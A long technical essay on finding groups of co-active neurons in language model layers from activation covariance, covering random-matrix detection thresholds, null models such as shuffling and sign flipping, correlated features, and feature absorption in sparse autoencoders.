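In *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011) simulated 20 cells with two overlapping assemblies, cells 5 to 9 and cells 8 to 12. The eigenvectors mixed the two assemblies' activity, but they separated it when the assemblies had no cells in common.

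The eigenvalues still gave the right count in many simulations. In networks of 40 cells with up to ten separate assemblies, the number of eigenvalues above the edge matched the number of assemblies whenever cells fired at least five times as often as usual while their assembly was active. With smaller increases in firing, the count was too low. The count was also correct for three overlapping assemblies with one cell that belonged to all three.

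Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues also used eigenvalues below the bulk to count the cells involved. If m cells have variance 1 and every pair has correlation r, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + (m−1)r and m − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − r. When r is large enough, the first lies above the bulk and the others lie below it, so the number of eigenvalues outside the bulk is m. This would be much harder in a language model. If a feature shifts ten neurons by 5σ on one token in a thousand, r is only about 0.024. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the small eigenvalues would separate from the bulk only after about 17 million tokens, although 160,000 are enough to detect the group.

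They solved the overlap problem using only the correlations. They treated each cell as a point in the space of the leading eigenvectors, as in the picture of the six neurons above. Cells that belong only to the same assembly lie in almost the same direction from the origin, at right angles to cells that belong only to another assembly. They used a clustering algorithm to find each assembly's members, then averaged the cells that belonged to just that assembly to get its direction. This correctly identified all three overlapping assemblies in the simulation. So covariance can sometimes separate overlapping groups, but this method needs every group to have some cells that belong to no other group.

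ICA doesn't need such cells. Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort (2013), in *Detecting cell assemblies in large neuronal populations*, compared three methods based on PCA and ICA in simulations, combined features of them in a new procedure, and used it to find assemblies in the rat hippocampus. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* describes a typical version of the procedure:

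1. Count spikes in short intervals and scale each cell's counts to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Keep the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix whose eigenvalues exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge.
3. Run FastICA on the data within the space of those eigenvectors.
4. Split each component's weights into large and small ones, using the cutoff that best separates the two sets, and treat the cells with large weights as members.

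*Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* follows the same first three steps with intervals of 20 milliseconds. Some independent evidence also suggests that ICA works well when assemblies overlap. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (2018) compared several algorithms on simulated recordings with assemblies of varying size and overlap. ICA was among the methods that performed well, while a method that rotates principal components without ICA did less well.

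The same procedure could be applied to language model activations, with far more data. In one recording, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found three assemblies among 56 cells, using about two minutes of activity, or roughly 3,900 intervals. The procedure works because there are far fewer assemblies than cells, so most eigenvalues fall in the bulk and the exceptions are easy to count. A language model layer may represent thousands of features, in which case the count can fail.

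### As many features as neurons

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 features, and each feature shifts a random group of ten neurons, some up and some down, with θ = 0.25. The eigenvalues of the true covariance then spread continuously from about σ² to 2σ². Given enough tokens, each feature would produce an isolated eigenvalue if it were the only one, but together the features produce a wider bulk with no isolated eigenvalues.

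With more features than dimensions, the eigenvalues can be ambiguous even without noise. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, describe a model that stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" as opposite directions along a third axis. If W is the matrix of these five directions, W·Wᵀ has eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Somewhat shorter vectors arranged in a square or pentagon would give the plane the same two eigenvalues of 1.5. Ivanov and colleagues work with weights, so they know the individual directions and can measure how each one is distributed across the eigenvectors, which a researcher who has only the covariance cannot do.

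Theorists call this the *extensive-rank* case, because the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons. They distinguish *denoising*, which means estimating A·Aᵀ, the features' total contribution to the covariance, from *factorisation*, which means finding A itself and therefore the groups. *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a denoising algorithm for a similar problem, in which the researcher observes a whole data matrix rather than its covariance. The algorithm separated a high-rank matrix from sparse noise under a wider range of conditions than three established methods did. But even a perfect estimate of A·Aᵀ would leave the rotation unknown.

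Factorisation has proved much harder to analyse. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025) summarises earlier calculations in which a number of samples proportional to the number of dimensions was enough to recover a dictionary. Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues showed in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (2021) that these calculations left out correlations between the unknown variables, so their results were not exact. When they expanded the solution as a series, stopping at the second term gave the earlier result, but the third term was not zero.

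Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, found that the answer changes abruptly with the amount of noise. They study

Y = √(λ/N)·X·Xᵀ + Z,

where Z is symmetric Gaussian noise and X is a matrix of N rows and M columns with independent random entries. In the language of neuron groups, Y is a noisy covariance, N is the number of neurons and each column of X is a feature. A large λ means little noise. For a single feature, an isolated eigenvalue appears at λ = 1. So, if the features add little to each neuron's total variance, λ is roughly the number of tokens divided by the number needed to detect one feature on its own.

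If the entries of X are Gaussian, factorisation is impossible at any noise level, because a rotated X is just as likely as the original. If they are all +1 or −1, most rotations produce entries with other values, so X can in principle be distinguished from its rotations. Simulations by Barbier and colleagues suggest that this is possible only above a critical value of λ. Below it, knowing that the entries are +1 or −1 does not help. The best possible estimate of X·Xᵀ keeps the eigenvectors of Y and corrects only the eigenvalues, and X cannot be recovered. Above the critical value, Y contains enough information to recover X, apart from the order and signs of its columns.

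The cases where X has ±1 entries and where X is Gaussian provably differ once λ is large enough, because a matrix of +1s and −1s contains at most one bit of information per entry, whereas the amount that Y reveals about a Gaussian X grows without limit as the noise falls. The evidence for the exact location of the transition, and for there being only one, comes from simulations and non-rigorous calculations. The equations that Maillard and colleagues had criticised seem to be correct above the transition.

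Even when the data contain enough information to recover X, finding it can still be impractical. Barbier and colleagues simulated 40 neurons and 28 features, using a Monte Carlo algorithm that explores possible values of X at random. The algorithm beat the method that corrects only eigenvalues when it started from the true X and λ exceeded about 7.5, but it did worse when it started from a random X. Averaging 32 random starts only matched the eigenvalue method. They expect efficient algorithms to fail above the transition even when there is very little noise.

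Overlapping groups could be easier to tell apart in language models than in the model of Barbier and colleagues, where every feature shifts every neuron. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 features shifts a group of ten neurons by 5σ on one token in a thousand. Each neuron belongs to about ten groups and shares a group with about 90 other neurons. Two groups rarely have more than one neuron in common, so these 90 partners form about ten clusters of nine. Each partner is correlated with the eight others in its cluster and, on average, with fewer than one partner outside it. With about 200,000 tokens, nearly all of these correlations would pass the pairwise test, and the clusters would reveal the groups even though no eigenvalue is clearly separated from the rest.

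This stops working when the groups are larger. With 10,000 random groups of 100 neurons, a pair of neurons would share one group on average by chance, and about 63 percent of all pairs would share at least one, so the clusters would merge. Groups with a common core, like the weekday groups that Shafran and colleagues found in GPT-2, are also harder to separate than random ones, because a search would have to rely on the neurons unique to each day.

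## How correlated and heavy-tailed activations change what can be detected

The white-noise threshold √γ assumes that all neurons have equal, independent noise and that tokens are independent. Real layers violate all these assumptions, so the positions also disagree about whether an eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur edge means anything in a real model. Each violation moves the edge by a different amount. For example, in the strong group from earlier sections, a feature shifts ten neurons out of 10,000 by 5σ on one token in a thousand. With a million tokens and σ² = 1, the group's eigenvalue is about 1.30 and the noise eigenvalues should end at 1.21.

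### Neurons with unequal variances

Suppose a tenth of the neurons have noise variance 4 instead of 1. Their noise eigenvalues then reach about 4.3, and a thousand of them are larger than the group's eigenvalue. More text doesn't help, because the noisy neurons' eigenvalues converge to 4 while the group's converges to 1.25.

In this example, a careful researcher could still find the group. The eigenvalues of the quieter neurons go up to about 1.20, those of the noisier ones start at about 3.76, and the group's eigenvalue is the only one in between. In a real layer, the variances probably vary continuously and leave no gap.

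The usual remedy is to standardise the neurons, which means using their correlations instead of their covariances. El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, proved that for a broad class of data, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix behave as if the variables had started with equal variances, so the noise edge returns to 1.21.

Standardising weakens a group's signal, because it removes the feature's effect on its members' variances. The strong group weakens slightly, with θ falling from 0.25 to 0.22 and the eigenvalue from 1.30 to about 1.27, so reaching the threshold takes about 210,000 tokens instead of 160,000. A group of two loses about half its strength and needs about four times as many tokens. But the lost evidence was unreliable, because it came from the variances, which diagonal thresholding also uses.

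### Correlated background activity

Standardising does not remove correlations between neurons. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, give the threshold when the background has an arbitrary covariance matrix. Let t stand for the background's true eigenvalues, and let α be the true variance along the group's direction. The group produces an eigenvalue separate from the background only if

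γ · (average of t²/(α − t)² over all t) < 1.

If every t equals 1, the condition becomes θ > √γ, as before. Background directions contribute most when their variance is close to α. If the condition holds, the group's sample eigenvalue converges to

λ = α · (1 + γ · average of t/(α − t)).

If it fails, the sample eigenvalue ends up at the edge of the noise or inside it.

In an example by Bai and Yao, a third of the background eigenvalues are 1, a third are 4 and a third are 10, with γ = 0.3. The sample eigenvalues fill two ranges, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18. A group needs a true variance above 13.2 to produce a sample eigenvalue above both ranges, even though the largest background variance is only 10. A group with a true variance between 1.40 and 2.57 produces a sample eigenvalue in the gap between the ranges. The theorem assumes that the groups and the background occupy separate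 blocks of variables and that fourth moments are finite. *Generalized Four Moment Theorem and an Application to CLT for Spiked Eigenvalues* (2018) relaxes these conditions.

The formula is little help if the background eigenvalues decline smoothly, as in a *power law*, where the j-th largest is proportional to 1/j or some other power of j. For 10,000 standardised neurons and a background proportional to 1/j, the largest eigenvalue is about 1,022, the hundredth is 10.2 and the thousandth is 1.02. The strong group's eigenvalue would rank below more than 800 background eigenvalues and differ from its nearest neighbours by about 0.1 percent, which is less than the sampling error at a million tokens. Collecting more text would reduce that error but would not create an edge, because the true eigenvalues have none. A stronger feature would not help either, because ten standardised neurons have a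 total variance of 10. Even if they were perfectly correlated, about 100 background eigenvalues would be larger than theirs.

This background would also make a pairwise search fail. If its eigenvectors were unrelated to individual neurons, two neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, compared with 0.024 for two members of the strong group. Removing the 100 leading directions first would reduce the typical correlation to about 0.02, but it would also remove any large groups among those directions.

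### Tokens with larger activations overall

Some tokens may produce larger activations than others across the whole layer. El Karoui studied data of this kind, where the activations on token i are

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ·Γ·rᵢ.

Here μ is the mean, rᵢ is random noise, Γ is a fixed matrix, and the scale λᵢ is the same for every neuron. Even if the neurons are uncorrelated, their large values fall on the same tokens, and the Marchenko–Pastur law no longer holds.

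For example, suppose 1 percent of tokens have noise ten times as large as the rest, and the average variance is still 1. El Karoui's equations then give an edge of 2.5 instead of 1.21. The edge rises because these 10,000 tokens contribute half the total variance, so half of the estimate depends on a sample no larger than the number of neurons. If the size of a feature's shift does not depend on the noise scale, the method of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives a threshold of about 1 instead of 0.1. Detecting the strong group would take about 7.5 million tokens instead of 160,000, and the pairwise test would need about 25 times as many tokens as before.

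El Karoui recommends plotting the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them before using the Marchenko–Pastur law. Under the standard assumptions, all the vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other. With 10,000 independent Gaussian neurons, the squared length should vary by only about 1.4 percent from token to token. Transformers usually normalise the vector that enters an MLP layer, but this does not fix the length of the activation vector inside it. If the lengths vary too much, the researcher can rescale every activation vector to the same length, which restores the edge at 1.21 in the example.

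### Neighbouring tokens

The cost of using related tokens can be expressed as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent tokens that would give an equally accurate estimate. Suppose two unrelated neurons have the same pattern of dependence, so that each one's activations k tokens apart have correlation ρₖ. For estimating their covariance, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + 2·Σₖ ρₖ²).

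If neighbouring activations have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further token, a million tokens are equivalent to 600,000 independent ones. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and falls by 10 percent with each further token, they are equivalent to about 105,000. In the second case, the edge for Gaussian noise rises to 1.77, which is above the strong group's eigenvalue.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using tokens that are far apart, ideally one from each document. Collecting such a sample takes more compute, because the model still has to process the text before each token.

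### Rare extreme activations

A few extreme values can produce an isolated eigenvalue even when no neurons share a feature. Suppose 100 neurons all reach 100σ on a single token out of a million. That token adds 1 to the estimated variance along one direction, producing an eigenvalue of about 2.0. The eigenvector is concentrated on those 100 neurons, so they look like a group, although all the evidence comes from one token. Repeating the analysis on different text is a good check, because the eigenvalue should disappear if the neurons don't regularly activate together.

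*Robust* covariance estimators reduce the influence of extreme values. The simplest clips every activation at some maximum. Another rescales each token's vector to the same length, as above. *Tyler's estimator* repeats this rescaling, each time measuring length relative to its latest estimate of the covariance.

A rare feature with a strong effect also produces extreme values, so clipping activations at 3σ would reduce the strong group's θ from 0.25 to about 0.09, just below the threshold of 0.1. Rescaling by length is much safer here because it reduces the single extreme token's contribution from 1 to about 0.01. It has almost no effect on a token with the strong group's feature, since that token's squared length is only 2.5 percent above normal.

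### What spectra of real models look like

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, measured the covariance spectra of MLP layers in GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models that they trained from scratch, with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They computed each spectrum before and after the nonlinearity. One of their measures is the *participation ratio*,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the variance. It equals p if all p eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance.

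Before the nonlinearity, a few directions had most of the variance. Strong correlations are expected at this stage because an MLP layer computes its neurons' inputs from a smaller vector. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, each layer computes the inputs to 10,240 neurons from 2,560 numbers, so at least 7,680 eigenvalues of their covariance must be zero. The nonlinearity spread the variance over more directions, but the spectrum stayed far from that of independent noise. In two variants of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, which have 3,072 neurons per layer, the participation ratio after the nonlinearity was about 200 in one and just over 600 in the other.

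The optimiser also affected the spectrum. Variance before the nonlinearity was highly concentrated in the early layers with the common AdamW optimiser, and more even with the newer Muon. A background estimated from one model may therefore be wrong for another of the same size.

These measurements are good evidence that the textbook null is wrong. They do not show whether the layers have small groups, because adding the strong group to 10,000 neurons with equal noise would lower the participation ratio only from 10,000 to about 9,999.9. Jha and Reagen also treat tokens as independent. They describe their covariances as exact because they use every token in a batch, but covariances that are exact for one batch are still estimates for text in general.

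Liu, Paquette and Sous (*Spectral Lens*, 2026) found that activation spectra could predict how efficiently a model would train. They measured hidden states between transformer blocks in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to part of each spectrum. Within an architecture, the slope early in training predicted almost perfectly how batch sizes would rank by the number of tokens needed to reach a target loss. Runs with the same loss but different batch sizes had different spectra.

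Each of these fits covers only a factor of two in rank, such as the 100th to the 200th eigenvalue, so they do not show that the whole spectrum follows a power law. They also use hidden states rather than MLP neurons. But the results count against treating everything below the leading eigenvalues as noise. Liu and colleagues interpret the tail as directions that the model has not yet fully learned, some of which will matter for its task.

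Many transformers also have *outlier dimensions*, a few coordinates of the residual stream with far larger values than the rest. A coordinate whose standard deviation is 100 times the typical value has 10,000 times the typical variance, so it produces a very large eigenvalue by itself. This eigenvalue is not evidence of a group, and standardising removes it unless the coordinate is also correlated with others.

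### Studies that apply the Marchenko–Pastur law

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless separates signal from noise in language models with the textbook edge, and uses the result to detect hallucinated answers. As a model generates text, the method collects hidden activations from a sliding window of recent tokens and computes summary statistics of their spectrum, including its distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, uses these statistics to classify the text. On LLaMa-7B it reached an AUC of 0.89, where random guessing would score 0.5.

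Their null model treats activations as independent noise with equal variance. They argue that this suits language models because layer normalisation and training make activations roughly centred and only weakly correlated. But normalising each token's vector does not make its coordinates independent, and the tokens in a window come from consecutive text, so the samples may also be correlated.

The windows, which worked best with 25 to 50 tokens, are also too short to find groups. With 30 tokens and a single layer of 4,096 dimensions, γ is about 137, so θ would have to exceed 11.7 even if the null were correct. A feature active on one token in a thousand would usually not occur in the window.

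EigenTrack's accuracy shows that the spectrum contains useful information about the text, but is weak evidence that outliers are features. The classifier can use any difference between the two sets of spectra, whether or not the null is right, and Ettori and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled activations. They produced hallucinations by asking questions unrelated to the passage, so the prompts differed as well as the answers. Hallucinated text had spectra closer to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution but also larger leading eigenvalues, which is hard to explain as a simple shift towards noise.

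*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes outlier eigenvalues as carriers of causal information. Its evidence is a compression method that keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues are above the estimated edge, then retrains the smaller network to match the previous version. The method removed 81 percent of the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, while average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8 percent.

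This shows that the leading directions are enough for these tasks after retraining, but they may not each be a feature, since a few mixtures of features can preserve the same information. The edge also depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, so it isn't a natural boundary between signal and noise. Ettori starts the estimate of the noise variance from a quantile of the eigenvalues, and a higher quantile removes more directions. Ettori found that quantiles around the median gave the best balance between size and accuracy.

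### Shuffling, shifting and flipping signs

Researchers can get a more realistic null by altering the recorded activations in a way meant to destroy the relationships that groups create but preserve the data's other properties. The table gives approximate noise edges for the examples above, followed by the edges estimated from three kinds of altered data. An estimate that is too low leads to false discoveries.

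| Noise | True edge | Shuffled | Shifted | Signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| A tenth of neurons have variance 4 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 1% of tokens are ten times as large | 2.51 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.51 |
| Neighbouring tokens have correlation 0.9 | 1.77 | 1.21 | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| Power-law background | 1,022 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Shuffling is the basis of *parallel analysis*, which John Horn introduced in 1965. Horn simulated independent data with the same variances as the real data, and later versions shuffle the real data instead. Combined with the rule in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), the procedure is:

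1. Shuffle each neuron's activations across tokens, with a different random order for each neuron.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data.
3. Repeat this many times and find the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue.
4. If the real largest eigenvalue is above that value, accept it and compare the second largest with its shuffled counterparts. Continue until one fails.

Shuffling preserves each neuron's distribution, including its variance and any extreme values, so an eigenvalue that passes the shuffling test is unlikely to come from unequal variances or one neuron's heavy tail. But it may still come from correlated background activity, tokens with larger activations overall, or dependence between tokens. In the power-law example, more than 800 background eigenvalues would pass.

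Parallel analysis can also miss real groups. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that, in certain models, parallel analysis reliably selects large components but not smaller ones. If one broad direction accounts for half of every neuron's variance, shuffling turns that half into noise, so the estimated edge is twice as high as it should be and can hide a small group. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this problem shadowing. One remedy is to remove each large component after finding it, then repeat the analysis on what remains.

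Another objection to shuffling is that two equivalent descriptions of the same residual stream can give different answers. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) shows that rotating the coordinates leaves the eigenvalues of the real activations unchanged but can change those of the shuffled activations. This matters less for neurons, because an MLP layer's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes shuffling each one separately a reasonable choice.

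Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with signals that change slowly over time. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares several ways of altering such signals, including random shuffling and *circular shifting*, which moves a signal along in time and wraps the end around to the beginning. It argues that no method is always best, because each tests a different null hypothesis. In a language model, shifting each neuron by a different number of tokens would preserve the dependence between its activations on neighbouring tokens while breaking its alignment with other neurons. But like shuffling, it would also take tokens whose activations are large overall and scatter those activations across other tokens.

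Randomly flipping signs solves that problem because it preserves the size of each activation, so tokens with large activations keep them. After centring the data, the researcher multiplies each activation by +1 or −1 at random and computes the eigenvalues as before. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) proved in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* that this method controls false discoveries even when every entry of the data has a different noise variance, a case where shuffling can fail badly.

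The reasoning is simplest when the noise is symmetric around zero, because flipping its sign then leaves its distribution unchanged. Large activations in gated layers are nearly symmetric, but ReLU activations are not. Randomly flipping signs also destroys correlations between neurons and between tokens, so the method cannot rule out either kind of correlation as the cause of a large eigenvalue.

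### Gaussian data with the same covariance

None of these three methods preserves correlated background activity. A researcher can preserve it by generating Gaussian data with the same mean μ and covariance Σ as the real activations. If L is a matrix with L·Lᵀ = Σ and z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values, then μ + L·z has this distribution.

This null can test whether the activations have structure beyond their covariance, but not whether an eigenvalue is too large, because the artificial data have the same eigenvalues apart from sampling error. For example, the excess kurtosis along the strong group's true direction is about 40, compared with zero for Gaussian data. This does not prove there is a group, because in the earlier example where 1 percent of tokens were ten times as large, every direction would have an excess kurtosis of more than 70. The researcher therefore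 also needs to compare the group's direction with random ones.

The choice between matched and equal-variance Gaussian data matters in practice. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* changed the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Directions drawn from equal-variance noise changed the predictions much less than directions drawn from noise with the mean and covariance of real activations, so equal-variance noise was a poor baseline.

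Stefan also found that rotating a real activation barely changed the model's output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, while rotating an artificial activation with the same mean and covariance changed it immediately. Covariance cannot explain this difference, which suggests that real activations have additional structure that the model responds to, though the experiment did not identify neuron groups. Moving towards other real activations also had more effect than moving in matched random directions, but this result is less certain because Stefan later added that baseline effects might explain much of it.

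### An untrained network

The researcher can also run the same text through a network with the same architecture but random weights. This preserves the correlations that come from the architecture and the text and removes everything the model learned.

*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves that activations can be highly concentrated even before training. The paper measures this with the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values of the activation matrix divided by the square of the largest. For several kinds of random network, the stable rank stays below a constant no matter how wide the layer is.

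Much of this concentration can come from the neurons' nonzero means, which covariance subtracts. If a ReLU neuron's input is a standard Gaussian, the square of its average activation is 1/π of its average squared activation. In a layer of such neurons, the mean vector therefore accounts for about 32 percent of the total average squared activation, so the stable rank is at most about π.

Even after centring, the neurons in an untrained layer are still correlated. For example, in a layer of 10,240 ReLU neurons with random weights and 2,560 independent Gaussian inputs (the layer sizes in Gemma 3 4B), a linear function of the inputs explains about 73 percent of each neuron's variance. This linear part of the covariance has only 2,560 directions. After centring and standardising, the largest eigenvalue is about 6.9. With a million tokens, nearly 2,500 eigenvalues are above the Marchenko–Pastur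 edge for independent noise.

An eigenvalue that is much larger after training probably reflects something the model learned. But it could come from a broad pattern across thousands of neurons instead of a small group, and training can also change the overall size and correlation of the background.

An untrained layer can also contain real groups. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove a bound for transformers that depends on how often each token occurs in the text. Every token has its own embedding before training, so the neurons whose random weights happen to match the embedding of "the" all respond to that word. A group that appears both before and after training may therefore correspond to a real property of the text, even if training did not create it.

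## How features that occur together distort the groups found

Two neurons can vary together because one feature shifts both, or because each responds to a different feature and the two features tend to appear in the same texts. For example, articles that mention Christmas often mention December, so neurons for the two would be correlated even if the model represented them separately. Covariance alone often can't distinguish these cases, and more text doesn't help. Unlike the rotation ambiguity, this problem also affects groups that share no neurons.

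### When two groups look like one

Suppose two features shift separate groups of m neurons. Each feature is active on a fraction q of tokens, and the correlation between them is ρ. If they shift their members by a₁ and a₂, a neuron in the first group and a neuron in the second have covariance

a₁·a₂·ρ·q(1−q).

With group directions v₁ and v₂ and spike strengths θ₁ and θ₂, the whole matrix is

Σ = σ²·[I + θ₁·v₁v₁ᵀ + θ₂·v₂v₂ᵀ + ρ·√(θ₁θ₂)·(v₁v₂ᵀ + v₂v₁ᵀ)].

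This example has six neurons with σ² = 1. The first feature shifts neurons 1 to 3 with θ₁ = 3, and the second shifts neurons 4 to 6 with θ₂ = 1.5. The table shows how the leading eigenvector changes as ρ grows. The eigenvector is scaled so that the first group's entries are 1.

| ρ | Covariance between the groups | Leading eigenvector | Two largest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 4.00 and 2.50 |
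| 0.1 | 0.07 | (1, 1, 1, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14) | 4.03 and 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | (1, 1, 1, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37) | 4.23 and 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | (1, 1, 1, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52) | 4.55 and 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | (1, 1, 1, 0.68, 0.68, 0.68) | 5.30 and 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | (1, 1, 1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) | 5.50 and 1.00 |

At ρ = 1, the matrix is the same as if a single feature shifted all six neurons, three of them less strongly. If the two features are equally strong, any positive correlation makes the leading eigenvector of the true covariance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

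When the two groups are equally strong, the two eigenvalues are 1 + θ(1+ρ) and 1 + θ(1−ρ). Correlation therefore makes it easier to detect that some group exists and harder to see that there are two. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a single group with θ = 0.25 crosses the detection threshold at 160,000 tokens. With two such groups, the second eigenvalue crosses it at 640,000 tokens when ρ = 0.5 and at 16 million when ρ = 0.9.

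Two clear eigenvalues are not enough to determine what the features are. Two correlated features, one for each group, give the same covariance as three uncorrelated features: one that shifts every neuron in both groups and one specific to each group. The shared feature contributes a fraction ρ of the covariance within each group and all of the covariance between them. It could be a topic that the model represents, whereas in the two-feature description the topic exists only in the text.

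For two rare features that are equally common, ρ is roughly the share of tokens with one feature that also have the other. If each is active on one token in a thousand and they coincide a tenth of the time, ρ is only about 0.1, although they occur together 100 times as often as chance would predict. A pairwise search can still separate the two groups of neurons in a small sample. If each feature shifts ten neurons by 5σ, pairs within a group pass the test at about 59,000 tokens, while pairs with one neuron from each group pass at about 5.9 million. A researcher who collects 10 million tokens and keeps every significant correlation will merge the two groups. A cutoff based on the size of the correlation avoids this, but the researcher then has to decide how large a correlation within a group should be.

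### Why a network may arrange features by co-occurrence

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that co-occurrence can also shape how a network stores its features. In their experimental setting, *Bag-of-Words Superposition*, each data point records, with a 1 or a 0, whether each of 10,000 common words appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The words serve as the features, so the researchers know the features in advance, and the correlations between them come from real text.

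They trained a small network on about 1.6 million of these lists. It compresses a list f into a few hundred or a thousand numbers with a matrix W, then tries to rebuild it. If wᵢ is the column of W for word i, the reconstruction of that word is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ ).

The sum is the interference from other words. This interference can help reconstruction, although the usual account of superposition describes it as noise that the network has to keep small or remove with the ReLU. If "December" and "Christmas" have directions with a positive inner product, the presence of "December" raises the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is often correct. A negative bias bᵢ and the ReLU prevent most false alarms when "December" appears without "Christmas".

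The benefit is easiest to see without the ReLU, where the best network projects the data onto its leading principal components. If those components contain all the variance, the interference on word i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)·fᵢ, which is the part of the signal that the word's own direction does not supply. This solution also needs smaller weights. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the squared weights add up to 1,000, whereas giving every word a direction of length one would bring the total to 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours arranging words by co-occurrence.

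The trained networks with a ReLU did this too. Neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. The network could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" from a list containing only that word. In real passages, it explained more than half of the word's variance, and interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. Words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay.

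In this network, the leading components contain much of the information about "Beatles", so removing them to correct for correlated background activity would also remove that information. It would be safer to separate these shared directions and analyse them as well. Groups read from the weights can also be distorted, because training can build the text's co-occurrences into the weights.

A meaningful cluster is also weak evidence that the network represents each member well. Prieto and colleagues found that words with less than 30 percent of their variance explained still clustered by meaning. Not every orderly arrangement comes from co-occurrence, since a network trained on modular addition arranged numbers in a circle even though no numbers were correlated in its data.

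The setting is simple, and its compressed layer has no nonlinearity to single out individual neurons, so the results do not show how MLP neurons share features. A two-layer transformer trained to list the words seen so far developed similar clusters and arranged the months in a circle, but predicting the next token is a different task and may produce different arrangements.

### How sparse dictionaries mix features

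As the earlier example of two overlapping groups showed, a dictionary that mixes features can have a lower loss than the correct one if the features often occur together. David Chanin and co-authors have described three errors of this kind:

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging | Too few active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error |
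| **Relation between the features** | One always or nearly always implies the other | Any correlation | Any correlation |
| **Worse when** | The dictionary is wider or sparser | The dictionary is narrower | The limit on active latents is lower |

The SAEs in that study were trained on the residual stream, but the same reasoning applies to SAEs trained on neuron activations. There, a decoder column that mixes two features would make their two groups of neurons look like one.

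**Absorption.** In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features at right angles. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, active on 5 percent of inputs, occur only alongside another, active on 25 percent. The rarer feature's latent then had a decoder column that was the sum of both directions, and the common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer feature was active.

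Absorption reduces the loss because one active latent can reconstruct both features. Let f₁ be the common feature and f₂ a rarer feature that occurs only when f₁ does. Chanin and colleagues consider encoder vectors f₁ − δf₂ and f₂, with decoder columns f₁ and f₂ + δf₁. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. On tokens with both features, the latents' values add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1, which is complete absorption. If each decoder column must have length one, the total falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, but complete absorption still gives the lowest penalty.

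They found a clear example in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens beginning with "s", but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that feature. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they took out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

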